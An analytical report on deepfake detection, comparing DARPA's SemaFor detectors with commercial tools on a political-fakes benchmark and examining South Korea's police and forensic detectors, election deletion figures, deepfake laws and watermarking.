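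Detectors that look for statistical traces have held up better than DARPA expected. Trapeznikov and colleagues ran a contest in 2025 in which twelve teams submitted detectors without seeing the test videos. The videos came from 13 modern generators and 21 genuine sources, such as dashcams and talk shows. The leading detectors did well on unaltered videos, including some from generators that were new to them. Good designs typically started from large pre-trained vision models, and nothing in the results suggests that they worked by finding errors of meaning. But performance fell noticeably after common processing such as compression and resizing. DARPA was right that statistical traces are fragile, but its proposed alternative of looking for errors of meaning has become outdated faster.

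The argument still applies to contradictions between different media. Genuine footage of one war, captioned as another, contains no trace of a generator for a detector to find. Only comparison with other information can expose the false caption, and better video generators don't change that. But a forger who produces the text, sound and pictures together can keep them consistent, so checking for contradictions also works mainly against careless fakes and recycled material.

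### What happened to the software

In March 2024, six months before SemaFor ended, DARPA began handing over the results. By then the two programmes had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods", according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). The agency opened an online catalogue of open-source tools for researchers and companies, and launched AI FORCE, a series of short public contests. Entrants had to tell fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, including authentic images edited without AI. This test is useful because detectors often confuse ordinary retouching with forgery.

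The Digital Safety Research Institute took over AI FORCE under a March 2025 agreement. DARPA reported that the institute also announces the results and awards research grants at academic conferences. Its executive director helped to organise the video contest described above. *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (2025) describes an earlier contest in the same series, which covered 21,000 recordings and 17 speech generators. Some of the recordings had been processed to evade detection. Work on testing detectors has thus continued outside the government, using newer fakes than those SemaFor's teams faced.

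In 2025 DARPA hired Aptima, a defence contractor, to find markets for the technology, develop prototypes for civilian use and recruit partners, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. Aptima (2025) calls itself SemaFor's test and evaluation lead, a role that DARPA had given to PAR in 2021. If Aptima's description is right, a company that had evaluated the tools was then hired to find buyers for them, so customers would be wise to ask for tests by another organisation.

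There is little evidence that US agencies use the programmes' tools. About a year into SemaFor, Turek said at a conference that DARPA worked closely with partners in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement, and Health and Human Services, GovCIO Media reported. Accenture's task in SemaFor included assessing whether the tools would work for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign disinformation. None of these accounts names an agency that routinely uses a particular tool, or a case that a tool helped to solve. Intelligence agencies may have reasons to keep such use secret, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the tools are unused.

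Turek co-wrote *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which concluded from a workshop that research had not yet supplied the technical capabilities that new AI policies depended on.

### A test on real political fakes

The most damaging public evidence comes from *Fit for Purpose?*, a benchmark that researchers at Purdue University published in October 2025. It uses 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political incidents, nearly all of which circulated on social media between 2018 and September 2025. Ten professional annotators labelled each item as real or fake, and specialists in political deepfakes reviewed the doubtful cases. The team tested twelve academic detectors, three SemaFor detectors and a range of commercial tools.

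The three SemaFor detectors had an accuracy of 8.5% to 22.9% on images, and an AUC of 29.8% to 57.2%. The best academic AUC was 74.8%, while four commercial tools exceeded 94%. The table below covers selected detectors. The counts of fake and genuine images are calculated from the published percentages.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine images passed | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetection (SemaFor) | 32 of 173 | 11 of 15 | 22.9% | 42.5% |
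| KitwareDetector (SemaFor) | 1 of 173 | 15 of 15 | 8.5% | 57.2% |
| GANattribution (SemaFor) | 31 of 173 | 12 of 15 | 22.9% | 29.8% |
| SRM (academic) | 141 of 173 | 7 of 15 | 78.7% | 74.8% |
| F3Net (academic) | 168 of 173 | 0 of 15 | 89.4% | 71.5% |
| Hive (commercial) | 163 of 200 | 31 of 32 | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| AI or Not (commercial) | 176 of 200 | 31 of 32 | 89.2% | 95.0% |
| Reality Defender (commercial) | 188 of 199 | 28 of 32 | 93.5% | 95.8% |

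The SemaFor detectors failed by calling almost everything genuine. On videos, KitwareDetector caught none of 143 fakes and CNNDetection caught four. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, but with AUCs this low it would also have raised many false alarms. GANattribution caught 106 of the fake videos but correctly labelled only 6 of the 23 genuine ones.

Accuracy is a poor guide here because most of the collection is fake. A program that always answers "fake" would be right on 92% of the images used for the SemaFor and academic detectors, more than any of those detectors got right. F3Net came close, but it also called all 15 genuine images fake. When the researchers combined images and videos, F3Net was the only one of the fifteen open detectors to beat the always-fake program. Four commercial tools beat the always-fake program on images, but none did on videos.

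The small number of genuine files also limits what the benchmark can show. A tool that passes 31 of 32 genuine images might have a true specificity as low as 84%, which would be far too low for mass screening. The paper's file counts are inconsistent. Its text gives 214 fake and 18 genuine images, but the percentages for the commercial tools imply 200 and 32. For videos, the text gives 146 and 27, and the commercial results imply 141 and 32. The SemaFor and commercial detectors were also compared on different sets, apparently because the researchers left out images in which their software found no face.

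The paper also uses "false acceptance rate" inconsistently. In the tables, it is the share of fakes that a detector passes as genuine, but the text describes Hive's 66% rate on videos as a tendency to call real videos fake. In fact, Hive missed 93 of 141 fake videos and wrongly flagged only 3 of 32 genuine ones. The text makes the same mistake when it credits another product, Incode, with keeping false positives down because its rate is low.

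Even allowing for these problems, the SemaFor detectors missed at least 80% of the fake images. The researchers say this is because the tools were made for a different job and have not been maintained. CNNDetection was trained on images from a single generator, ProGAN, and the other two also target images from GANs, whereas most of the fakes in the benchmark date from 2023 and 2024. The academic detectors had the advantage of training on a newer collection of images from many generators. The researchers add that the low scores don't necessarily mean the SemaFor tools were badly designed.

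This defence is reasonable. The annotators' instructions also counted Photoshopped pictures, memes and cartoons as fake. A detector of GAN images is working correctly when it passes an edited photograph, but the benchmark counts this as an error. The three tools are a tiny sample of the hundreds that DARPA counted, and they examine single images, so the benchmark doesn't test MediFor's fused score or SemaFor's comparison of text, sound and pictures. It does show how one of these detectors could have misled a journalist or election official who downloaded it in 2025 and trusted it.

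### Should the state have bought its detectors?

The Pentagon has also tried buying detection technology. In December 2024 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, announced the $2.4 million contract with Hive, chosen from 36 companies. Biometric Update reported the contract at the time. MeriTalk's *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech* describes it as a contract for a prototype, and Hive announced that its models would run offline, on the customer's own computers, in support of the intelligence agencies.

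Hive's contract price was less than a quarter of the maximum for SRI's SemaFor contract alone, although SRI had to do new research and Hive already had a product. Hive's two-year contract ends around December 2026, and neither the Pentagon nor Hive appears to have published any results. The best available evidence is the Purdue benchmark, nine months into the contract, in which Hive detected 82% of fake images but only 34% of fake videos. The benchmark tested Hive's public service, and the Pentagon's version may be better or worse. The Pentagon's version is also offline, so it gets no improvements until someone installs them.

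The government could hardly have bought a forensic platform in 2016, since, according to DARPA, no complete one existed. The case for funding research was strong then, and it probably still is for problems that companies neglect, such as attribution. By 2024, however, several companies sold tools for ordinary image detection that were far better than the SemaFor detectors in the benchmark, and they had a commercial reason to keep them up to date.

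But a purchaser can easily choose badly. Of the nine commercial image tools in the benchmark, four had a lower AUC than the best academic detector, which is free to use. Four had an accuracy below 65%, although several companies advertise 98% or more. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model, had the highest AUC of any system tested, at 97% on images and 85% on videos. The researchers suggest that paid models benefit from looking up information online. If so, they may do much worse on a fake that no fact-checker has seen yet, and an intelligence agency could not use that ability on an offline computer.

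The government should therefore buy most of its detectors but build the tests by which it chooses them. MediFor's logged edits and hidden test files were expensive to produce, and no vendor has much reason to pay for a test on which its own product might do badly. They also become less useful unless someone keeps adding new fakes. The Pentagon has other suppliers. Reality Defender, the most accurate image tool in the benchmark, was a joint winner of a 2025 contest held by the Defense Innovation Unit and Japan's defence ministry, PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025) announced. To know when to switch from Hive, though, the department would have to test both products regularly on the kinds of files its analysts receive.

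## What has South Korea built, and how has it performed?

South Korean agencies use two deepfake detectors developed by the state. The police have had theirs since March 2024 and use it in criminal investigations. The National Forensic Service, the state laboratory that examines evidence for the police, finished another in April 2025 and shares it with election officials. The government has got further than DARPA in that named agencies use its software on real cases. It has published a good deal about how often agencies use the detectors, but very little about their error rates.

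### The police tool

South Korean police trained their deepfake detection tool on 5.2 million items from about 5,400 Koreans and "related figures" because the existing model had been trained on Western data, according to The Korea Times' *Police develop deepfake detection tool to stamp out AI-driven crimes*. The tool takes five to ten minutes to judge a suspicious video and produces a result sheet for investigators. At that speed, one copy running continuously could check 144 to 288 videos a day, which is enough for a police unit investigating complaints but far too few for screening YouTube uploads.

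The police put the tool's chance of a correct verdict at 80%. They didn't explain whether this was its sensitivity, its specificity or its accuracy on some mixture of files. They said they would use the results to guide investigations, not as direct evidence, and would also consult experts from universities and companies in election cases.

This caution was justified. Suppose the tool correctly classifies 80% of fake videos and 80% of genuine ones, and that 90 of every 100 videos it receives are fake, because people seldom report genuine ones. It would flag 72 fakes and 2 genuine videos, so 97% of its flags would be right, but officers already suspected those videos. It would pass the other 26 videos, 18 of which would be fake, so if officers dropped every case in which the tool found nothing, most of the cases they dropped would involve fakes.

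The police still use the tool and say that they keep improving it, but they don't seem to have published a newer accuracy figure.

### The forensic service's model

The forensic service developed its model with the interior ministry. According to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025), they used about 2.31 million items (690,000 videos and 1.62 million audio recordings) from public collections and their own productions. The model accepts images, video and audio. It gives the probability that a file is synthetic and the degree of manipulation at each point in time, and it can show manipulation in particular parts of a face, such as the eyes, nose or mouth. An examiner can then check the marked seconds or region and judge whether the software has found anything real, which wouldn't be possible if the model gave only a verdict.

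In one case, someone took a photo of a person's face from social media, merged it with a nude image and circulated the result on a messaging service. The model detected distortions along the edge of the inserted face. Asia Business Daily described the finding as decisive evidence for blocking the image and starting an investigation. The finding proved that the image was fake but did not identify who made it.

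In May and June 2025, the first two months of use, the service analysed 60 pieces of evidence from 15 cases. Thirteen of the cases concerned presidential candidates and two concerned sexual crimes. The ministry called the analyses successful but didn't say what it counted as success. It hasn't published how many of the 60 items the model classified as fake, or whether anyone later checked the results against a confession or an original file.

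The election commission's detector, Aegis, also comes from the forensic service. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025) traced it to a publicly funded research project that the service had joined in April 2024 with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. Other participants included the police university, the technical university KAIST and Cleon, a company that generates artificial faces and voices. When the interior ministry announced its detection model three months after that article, it credited only itself and the service. Aegis is probably the same model or a closely related one, since both accounts describe a forensic service detector that the commission used in the 2025 election.

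Aegis's developers designed it to recognise images from diffusion models, which create a picture by gradually removing noise and had largely replaced GANs. This was sensible because SemaFor's GAN detectors did badly on newer fakes. The forensic service also said it was equipping Aegis to judge whether a fake was made with malicious intent. SemaFor had attempted this too, and there is no public evidence that Aegis does it any better.

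### From 76% to 92%

The version announced in March 2026 examines the flow of the whole video and also searches particular areas, such as the face, for traces of manipulation. Both checks are useful because a face swap leaves traces mainly around the face, while a fully generated video has no inserted face but may move unnaturally.

Say Hi Korean reported that the government put the new model's accuracy at about 92%, compared with 76% for the existing model. On these figures, the share of wrong verdicts fell from 24% to about 8%. The existing model is probably the one from 2025. If so, these figures imply that the software used in the first 15 cases misjudged about a quarter of the files in this test.

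How the ministry measured the 92% is mostly unknown. It told reporters, according to Ahn, that the figure came from "actual validation" and that the design responds to content from the latest generators. It gave no number of files, no list of generators, no share of fakes and no separate error rates. Very different detectors could achieve 92% on a test of 100 files:

| Fakes in the test | Fakes caught | Genuine files passed | Accuracy |
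|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 92% |
| 50 | 42 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 92% |
| 90 | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92% |

The detector in the last row would be dangerous in an election because it would label four out of five genuine campaign videos as fake. Nothing suggests that the Korean model is this bad, but test collections this lopsided are common, and the ministry could rule out such poor performance by publishing the model's two error rates. Even with good error rates, most of the videos the model flagged would be genuine if the commission screened ordinary uploads, where fakes are rare.

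It's also unclear whether the 92% figure refers to the winning entry in the December 2025 competition, a combination of several entries, or a model that the forensic service built afterwards. Officials can compare results from the five models chosen for the commission, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. The organisers could check this by testing all five on the same files and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

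### What the election figures count

In support of the new model, the ministry said that 388 illegal election items were detected in 2024 and 10,510 in 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos* reports the same figures as the number of videos that the election commission asked platforms to delete.

The commission's records from 2024 support the newspaper's description. Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online... Election Commission Requests Deletion of 73,000 Cases* reported that, by the day before the vote, the commission had responded to deepfakes with 384 deletion requests, two requests to comply with the law and one warning, for a total of 387. A year later, Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance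 Personnel* gave 387 as the number of deepfake posts "detected" in the same period. So the figure is a count of the measures officials took, nearly all of them deletion requests.

Such a count rises when people post more fakes, but also when more officials look for them. For the presidential election, the commission set up a special task force on April 9, 2025, and deployed large numbers of monitors. The count may also rise when many accounts post the same clip, if each copy needs its own request. The increase from 388 to 10,510 is so large that deepfakes surely became more common, but it doesn't measure how much more common, or how many the detector caught.

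The ministry credited the shared model, Aegis, with contributing to the detection and deletion of more than 10,000 items, but the commission doesn't run every video through it. Human monitors first watch and listen to a video. If they can't easily tell whether it is fake, they use Aegis or another program, and AI experts then make a judgement. Many of the videos from 2025 were crude, including one of the candidate Lee Jae-myung in prison clothing and another of the politician Han Dong-hoon taking off a wig. A monitor who follows the news would hardly need software to recognise either as fake. The commission hasn't published how many videos monitors checked with software, so Aegis may have examined thousands of them or only a few dozen.

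A deletion request doesn't always lead to deletion, either. The commission told parliament that it had found 251,379 illegal election posts, with or without AI, across four elections between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 11,105, about 4%, were still online despite its requests, according to Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong*. The problem was worst on foreign platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. A more accurate detector would not have removed these posts, since officials had already found them.

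### The local elections of June 2026

The new model's first national test was the local elections of June 3, 2026. By May 20, the commission had made 8,832 requests to delete deepfakes, Korea JoongAng Daily reported. About a week later, the number had passed 10,300, and officials expected it to exceed the total for the presidential election, according to Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*.

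Very few of these cases went beyond a deletion request. By May 20, the commission had filed two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one stronger measure for every 250 deletion requests. A deletion request is the practical remedy for officials who want a video removed before the vote, because it is quick. But relying on these requests also means that courts almost never examine whether the commission was right to call a video AI-generated. If the software wrongly flags a genuine video and the experts confirm the result, a candidate may lose a lawful advertisement in the last days of a campaign, with little time to object.

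The police figures look more impressive but are even weaker evidence of how well the detector works, because they include rumours and written lies that involved no AI. By May 27 the police had caught 921 people on suspicion of spreading false claims about candidates, Digital Today reported. After the vote, Kim's *Police crack down on 4,191 election law violators in local vote* put the total for all election offences at 4,191 people, with smear campaigns the largest group. The police then investigated intensively for four months, and the time limit for bringing cases expired on December 3, as Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* (2026) had noted.

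Neither the ministry nor the commission appears to have published a final count of deepfakes from the June election, or any evaluation of how the model performed in it. An evaluation would take fairly little work, because the commission has thousands of videos that human monitors, and experts in harder cases, have already judged. It could run the model on these and a sample of genuine campaign videos to see whether the model still reached 92% on files that had circulated in a Korean election. Some of the human judgements would be wrong, but the result would still be far more informative than the figure from March.

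### Used in a case or solved it?

The police have made the boldest claims for detection. On August 13 they announced that they had arrested 419 people for deepfake crimes between January and July and detained 17 of them, as 조 (2026) reported in *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속*. The headline attributes the arrests to detection technology. According to ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* (2026), an automated summary of a Seoul Economic Daily report, the police have used the tool in 1,636 investigations since its launch. They combine it with forensic analysis of the video and searches for digital traces on devices and in accounts.

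The tool's result concerns only the file it examines, but to arrest someone, the police need to know who made or spread that file. As 박 points out, identifying the offender is a separate problem from improving detection, and it requires other evidence, such as the original file, links to the posts, login records and traces of the program the offender used. The 1,636 investigations counted as using the tool may include some in which it was essential, for example because a suspect insisted that a video was real, and others in which officers ran it only to confirm what the victim had already told them.

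A recent case shows how the police can find a suspect without a detector. Jung (2026) reports in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* that on September 16, 2026, police arrested an officer from a Seoul police station who is accused of making more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew. The case began when police in Busan investigated a Telegram chat room. The officer had about 5,600 illegal images and videos, including some 2,600 deepfakes and 1,300 secretly filmed videos of real events. A detector could have helped to separate the deepfakes from the real footage, which matters for the charges, but only after the police had identified him.

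The totals also don't show that the tool leads to more arrests. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) reports that police made 1,438 arrests over deepfakes in the year to October 2025, using undercover work and cooperation with platforms as well as software. That is about 120 a month, compared with 60 a month in the first seven months of 2026. But the earlier figure comes from a special crackdown, and the later one may include only cases in which officers used the tool, so arrests haven't necessarily halved. To measure the tool's effect, the police would have to compare similar cases with and without it, or at least record how its result affected each case.

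The police have given a more useful figure for another program, which they introduced in July 2026 to deal with sexual exploitation material. It cut the time for an investigation from 320 hours to 3, according to *Police deploy an AI detection program to tackle sexual exploitation materials* (Kim, 2026). This is the police's own claim, and it concerns speed, not accuracy. But unlike the number of investigations, it describes a change that the program made.

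### Sexual deepfakes

On June 25, 2026, the interior ministry agreed to share the forensic service's model with the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family and the Broadcasting and Media Communications Commission, the media regulator. Under the agreement, staff run the model on videos they receive that are suspicious or concern a victim, then pass the results to the people who delete or block material and support victims. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Use 'AI Deepfake Analysis Model' to Respond to Sexual Crimes* (2026) reports that the gender ministry will use the model alongside its existing commercial detectors, while the regulator deals with the platforms. The agencies also promised to limit the copying, sharing and storage of the videos, which is important because the videos themselves can harm victims.

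Fast software that ordinary staff can run is more useful than laboratory examination for reviewing sexual deepfakes, because there are so many videos. Requests for corrective action over sexual deepfakes rose from 3,574 in 2022 to 23,107 in 2024. *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports that the regulator had more than 17,000 such videos up for review by August 2026, already more than in all of 2025. That is about 70 a day, while the forensic service examined one piece of evidence a day in its first two months.

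It's less clear that difficulty detecting fakes delays the removal of these videos. The person shown usually knows that the scene never happened. If the video is real, someone probably filmed or shared it without consent, and the victim needs it removed just as urgently. The agencies should therefore not make removal depend on a positive result, since the model will miss some fakes. The model could still help find altered copies, choose the right criminal charge, or assess videos whose subject nobody has identified.

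*As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026) reports that police, parliamentary and regulatory officials at an August 2026 forum said overseas platforms and easy-to-use AI tools also make removal and punishment harder. A state-built detector can't make a foreign company answer a request. The three agencies have not yet published results showing whether videos are now taken down sooner.

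### The Kim Soo-hyun recording

In the best-known Korean case of a suspected voice deepfake, the forensic service could not determine whether the voice was fake. In March 2025, Kim Se-eui, who runs the YouTube channel HoverLab, made allegations about the actor Kim Soo-hyun's relationship with the late actor Kim Sae-ron. The most damaging item was a recording of what seemed to be her voice, saying that they had started dating when she was in middle school.

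*AI-fabricated witch hunt against Kim Soo-hyun may be 1st of many* (2026), an article in The Korea Times, cites a civic group's estimate that the media published 2,026 articles in the eight days after the first allegation. That count covers the whole scandal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the recording. But the newspaper plausibly argues that people would have been more sceptical of a written statement from an already controversial YouTuber, whereas a familiar voice sounded like proof. Kim Soo-hyun denied the allegations at a press conference but convinced few people.

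The police asked the forensic service whether someone had used AI to manipulate the recording. The service said it could not tell because the file was not the original. Compressing a recording, or playing it through a speaker and recording it again, can blur the traces that examiners look for. An original file may also contain information about the device and the time of recording, which examiners can compare with the account they were given.

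Yet the ministry had promoted the forensic model in July 2025 as particularly good at analysing evidence that had lost data or sound quality through repeated uploads and downloads. It isn't public whether the examiners ran the model on this recording. They may have obtained a score and considered it too weak to report. If so, they were right to withhold it, because the public could have treated a doubtful verdict from a state laboratory as conclusive. Still, the police will usually have only copies, since the person with the original is often the suspect.

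The police concluded that the recording was a fabrication from other evidence, including how the file had spread, the statements of those involved, signs that someone had altered messages from the chat service KakaoTalk, and several conflicting versions of the recording. Kim Soo-hyun's lawyer, Ko Sang-rok, said the source had given different people completely different recordings of what was supposedly the same conversation. Conflicting recordings are strong evidence of fabrication that anyone can understand without trusting software, but they are weaker evidence that AI produced the voice. The police could not establish with absolute certainty that the file had been manipulated.

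A court held a hearing on Kim Se-eui's arrest warrant on May 26, 2026, more than 14 months after the first allegation. By late June he was in custody on charges of spreading false information. Lee Chang-hyun, a law professor and former prosecutor, told the newspaper that it may be hard to decide how prosecutors should prove such a fabrication at trial. He also expected advances in technology to make fakes easier to detect. Better software can help with many files, but it can't recover information that a copy no longer contains. A more careful forger would distribute only one version, which would leave the police with much less evidence.

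### The October 2026 plan

The police are paying for research on both detection and tracing. In October 2026 they announced a plan to extend detection from images and video to voice and text. The new software would check, for example, whether a speaker's lips match the voice and whether the speech matches the subtitles. This project costs 9.1 billion won and runs from 2025 to 2027, according to 박. A second project, on the forensics of AI models that people run on their own computers, has 10 billion won for 2026 to 2029. Together they cost roughly $13 million, not much more than the maximum DARPA agreed to pay SRI International for its part of SemaFor.

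Detection is only a small part of what the police spend on technology. 김 (2026) reports in *8시간 걸리던 계좌분석 9분 만에 끝… 수사현장 들어온 AI* that their budget for AI and advanced equipment has grown about fifteenfold in four years and also pays for unrelated work, such as analyzing bank accounts.

The work on locally run models is the more novel of the two projects. A commercial AI service may keep records that the police can request, but a person who runs a model at home to make fakes leaves traces only on their own devices. The police are developing ways to read AI programs' history and the user's prompts, and to identify the software used to make a fake. In a case like Kim Soo-hyun's, such traces could show how someone made a recording even if the only available copy is too poor to analyse. To find them, investigators would have to identify a suspect and seize the right device before anyone wiped it.

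The police have also placed 52 specialist AI analysts in provincial agencies, about three for each of the country's 18. They plan more training for ordinary investigators.

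## Can detection replace laws on making and labelling synthetic media?

Detection cannot replace these laws, because a detector's score doesn't take a video down, identify its maker or punish anyone. Software mainly helps at the start, when officials have to find a fake and judge whether AI made it. Labelling duties overlap more with detection, because a mark in a file also shows that AI made it. Marks produce far fewer false alarms than detectors, but they can identify only files from generators that add them.

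### One fake from upload to verdict

In February 2026, a man running for mayor of Nam District in the South Korean city of Ulsan posted a video that looked like a news report and claimed TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the story was invented and that the anchor's face and voice were AI-generated. The National Election Commission filed a complaint on February 9, and he withdrew from the race two weeks later. In December the Ulsan District Court fined him 2 million won (about $1,400), according to 이 (2026), in *타임 표지에 예비후보 얼굴 합성했다가”…딥페이크 선거운동 첫 고발, 유죄 판결*.

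Officials could establish the main fact without a detector, since anyone can check whom TIME has put on its cover. A detector could have confirmed that the anchor was synthetic, which mattered because Korean law punishes a false statement about a candidate more heavily if it comes in an unlabelled deepfake. But it could not show that the story was false or who had posted it, and every later step depended on the legal powers of the commission, the police and the court.

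The fine was small. But under the Public Official Election Act, anyone fined 1 million won or more for an election crime is also barred from running for office for five years after the judgment becomes final, which is probably the heavier penalty for a politician.

This was the first case referred under the provision on false statements made with deepfakes, but officials had already enforced other deepfake rules. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes fines of 5 million won each for two people in North Gyeongsang Province for breaking deepfake disclosure rules. An AI-generated summary, OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025), mentions action against three people even earlier, during the presidential election.

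### Finding the fake and judging it

Software is most useful for finding fakes. Seoul's city government has used AI since 2023 to search social media for sexual exploitation videos. The Seoul Metropolitan Government (2025) reported that it had cut the time between finding a video and reporting it for deletion from three hours to six minutes. But each report is a request, so deletion still depends on the platform.

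A detector's score is not enough to judge whether a video is legal. The election law forbids making, editing, sharing, showing or posting realistic AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won, according to 김 in *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it.

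A detector can help to establish only that AI made the material. The National Election Commission's casebook, *제9회 전국동시지방선거 정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), explains what else officials must decide:

- They must judge whether the material is hard to tell from reality. They disregard what a viewer could work out through close study or background knowledge, and a label makes no difference.
- They must judge whether it is campaigning. During the 90 days, a member of parliament may use a deepfake in a report on their own parliamentary work, but a supporter who makes one to publicise that work breaks the ban.
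- They must consider how someone used the software. A picture retouched by hand in Photoshop is outside the ban, while one made with the program's AI functions may fall under it. This is a hard distinction for detectors.

In sexual deepfake cases, courts have to decide questions other than whether an image is synthetic. 박 (2026) reported in *동료 여직원 얼굴 AI로 합성해 '연인처럼' SNS에…50대 구청 공무원 벌금형* that in September 2026 a judge fined a Seoul district official 6 million won for AI images that showed him and a colleague as a couple. The official argued that the images could not cause sexual shame. The judge held that the offence doesn't require nudity and that tight clothing that shows the body's shape can be enough.

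Proof that AI made an image can help the defence. A court in Goyang acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-generated images of nude women in a Telegram chat room, because the evidence did not establish that any real person was a victim. *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* (Jung, 2026) describes a bill under which such proof would help the prosecution instead. Making sexual images of fictional people who could pass for real would carry up to seven years in prison, and possessing or viewing them up to three. The bill was before a parliamentary subcommittee in August 2026.

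### Banning the technology or the lie

South Korea's legislators at first preferred to allow AI campaign material with a label. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, they chose the 90-day ban instead after Jang Dong-hyeok, then a member of the parliamentary committee, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse.

The digital rights group Open Net Korea has asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. In *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025), the group objects that the ban covers true statements, satire, and material that is labelled or has the consent of the person shown. It argues that the older offence of publishing false statements already covers the harmful cases.

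The Ulsan case partly supports this argument. The candidate posted his video before March 5, when the ban began, and the court could still convict him for the false statement. But proving a falsehood can take longer than an election campaign. Under the ban, officials can ask a platform to delete a realistic AI video without first finding out whether its content is true.

This speed makes detector errors more harmful. If only false statements are illegal, a candidate can defend a genuine video that software wrongly flags by showing that its content is true. If all realistic AI campaign videos are illegal, truth is no defence, and the candidate must prove how the video was made. The ban also covers material that does little obvious harm. In May 2026, thousands of people viewed an AI-generated image of a man resembling the candidate Cho Kuk, seen from behind as he carried shopping bags through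 a market. Cho's campaign denied making it.

### Getting the fake removed

Platforms take far longer to remove illegal posts than a detector takes to classify them. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* gives commission data on four elections between 2022 and 2025. Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete an illegal post, and foreign platforms took 13.6 days. About a tenth of the illegal posts on Facebook, Instagram and X stayed online.

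Deepfakes made up only 4% of these posts, and most of the others were about opinion polls, so the delay for deepfakes may have been different. If the delay was similar, many fakes reported to a foreign platform in the last two weeks of a campaign would still have been online on election day. The Korean police tool takes minutes per video, so even an instant detector would barely shorten the delay. A legal deadline with a serious penalty might shorten it more.

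### Finding and punishing the maker

Police finished investigating the June 2026 local elections on December 3. They had investigated 87 people for illegal campaigning with deepfakes and referred 26 to prosecutors (최, 2026, *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*). The table compares these figures with the commission's deletion requests.

| | 2025 presidential election | 2026 local elections |
|---|---|---|
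| Deepfake deletion requests | 10,510 | at least 10,319 |
| People investigated | 26 | 87 |
| People referred to prosecutors | 3 | 26 |
| Requests per person referred | about 3,500 | about 400 |

These ratios don't measure the chance of being caught, because one person can post many fakes and many people can share the same one. Some of the improvement may also come from a change in how cases were assigned. In 2026 the police handled all election crimes for the first time, so their 2025 figures may leave out suspects whom prosecutors investigated. But very few deletion requests led to a prosecution in either year.

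The police referred 30% of their deepfake suspects to prosecutors, almost the same as the 32% for all election suspects, so deepfake cases don't seem to have been unusually hard to pursue once police had identified a suspect. Of the 32 deepfake cases that police had opened by election day, 16 involved video, 15 involved images and one involved a voice, Asia Business Daily reported. Cloned voices may have been rare, or monitors may have missed them.

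Courts can punish sexual deepfakes more severely. In September 2026, a court sentenced an international student to 18 months in prison for making more than 1,100 of them (Park, 2026, *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*). A 2024 revision of the sexual crimes law also made it a crime to possess or watch such material.

### Do these laws deter anyone?

The best-known figures on sexual deepfakes come from the media regulator, which decides whether platforms should block them. The Korea Herald gives the number of cases sent to it for review:

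| Year | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| January to August 2026 | 17,378 |

The 32% fall in 2025 is consistent with the tougher law and the police crackdown that began in November 2024 having deterred people. But at the rate of the first eight months, the 2026 total will be about 26,000, the highest yet, even though the law had not become more lenient and the police had planned to continue the crackdown until October 2026.

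Neither change is good evidence about deterrence, because these figures also rise when people report or repost more videos, as do the election commission's deletion requests. Cheaper and better generators could also have increased the number of fakes even if the law deterred many people. Other counts are far lower. Jung cites a state-funded institute's figure of 550 reported deepfake sex crimes in 2024, about one for every 42 videos sent to the regulator that year.

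Teenagers accounted for 62% of the deepfake suspects in the first year of the crackdown, according to The Korea Herald. Many may not know the penalties or may not expect the police to find them. A better test of deterrence would compare sexual deepfakes with secretly filmed videos over the same period. Changes in victims' willingness to report should affect the number of reports for both, but the 2024 revision mainly concerned deepfakes.

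### Watermarks and signed records

Developers can make their generators' output recognisable in two main ways, one of which is a watermark. In a simplified version, the generator uses a secret key to divide an image's pixels into two equal groups, then makes the first group one step brighter and the second one step darker. The change is too small to see. To check an image, software with the key subtracts the total brightness of the second group from that of the first.

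Suppose that brightness varies randomly by about 20 steps from pixel to pixel. Three versions of the same image would then give these results:

| Version of the image | Signal from the watermark | Typical random variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, 1 million pixels | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 |
| Cropped to 10,000 pixels | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 |
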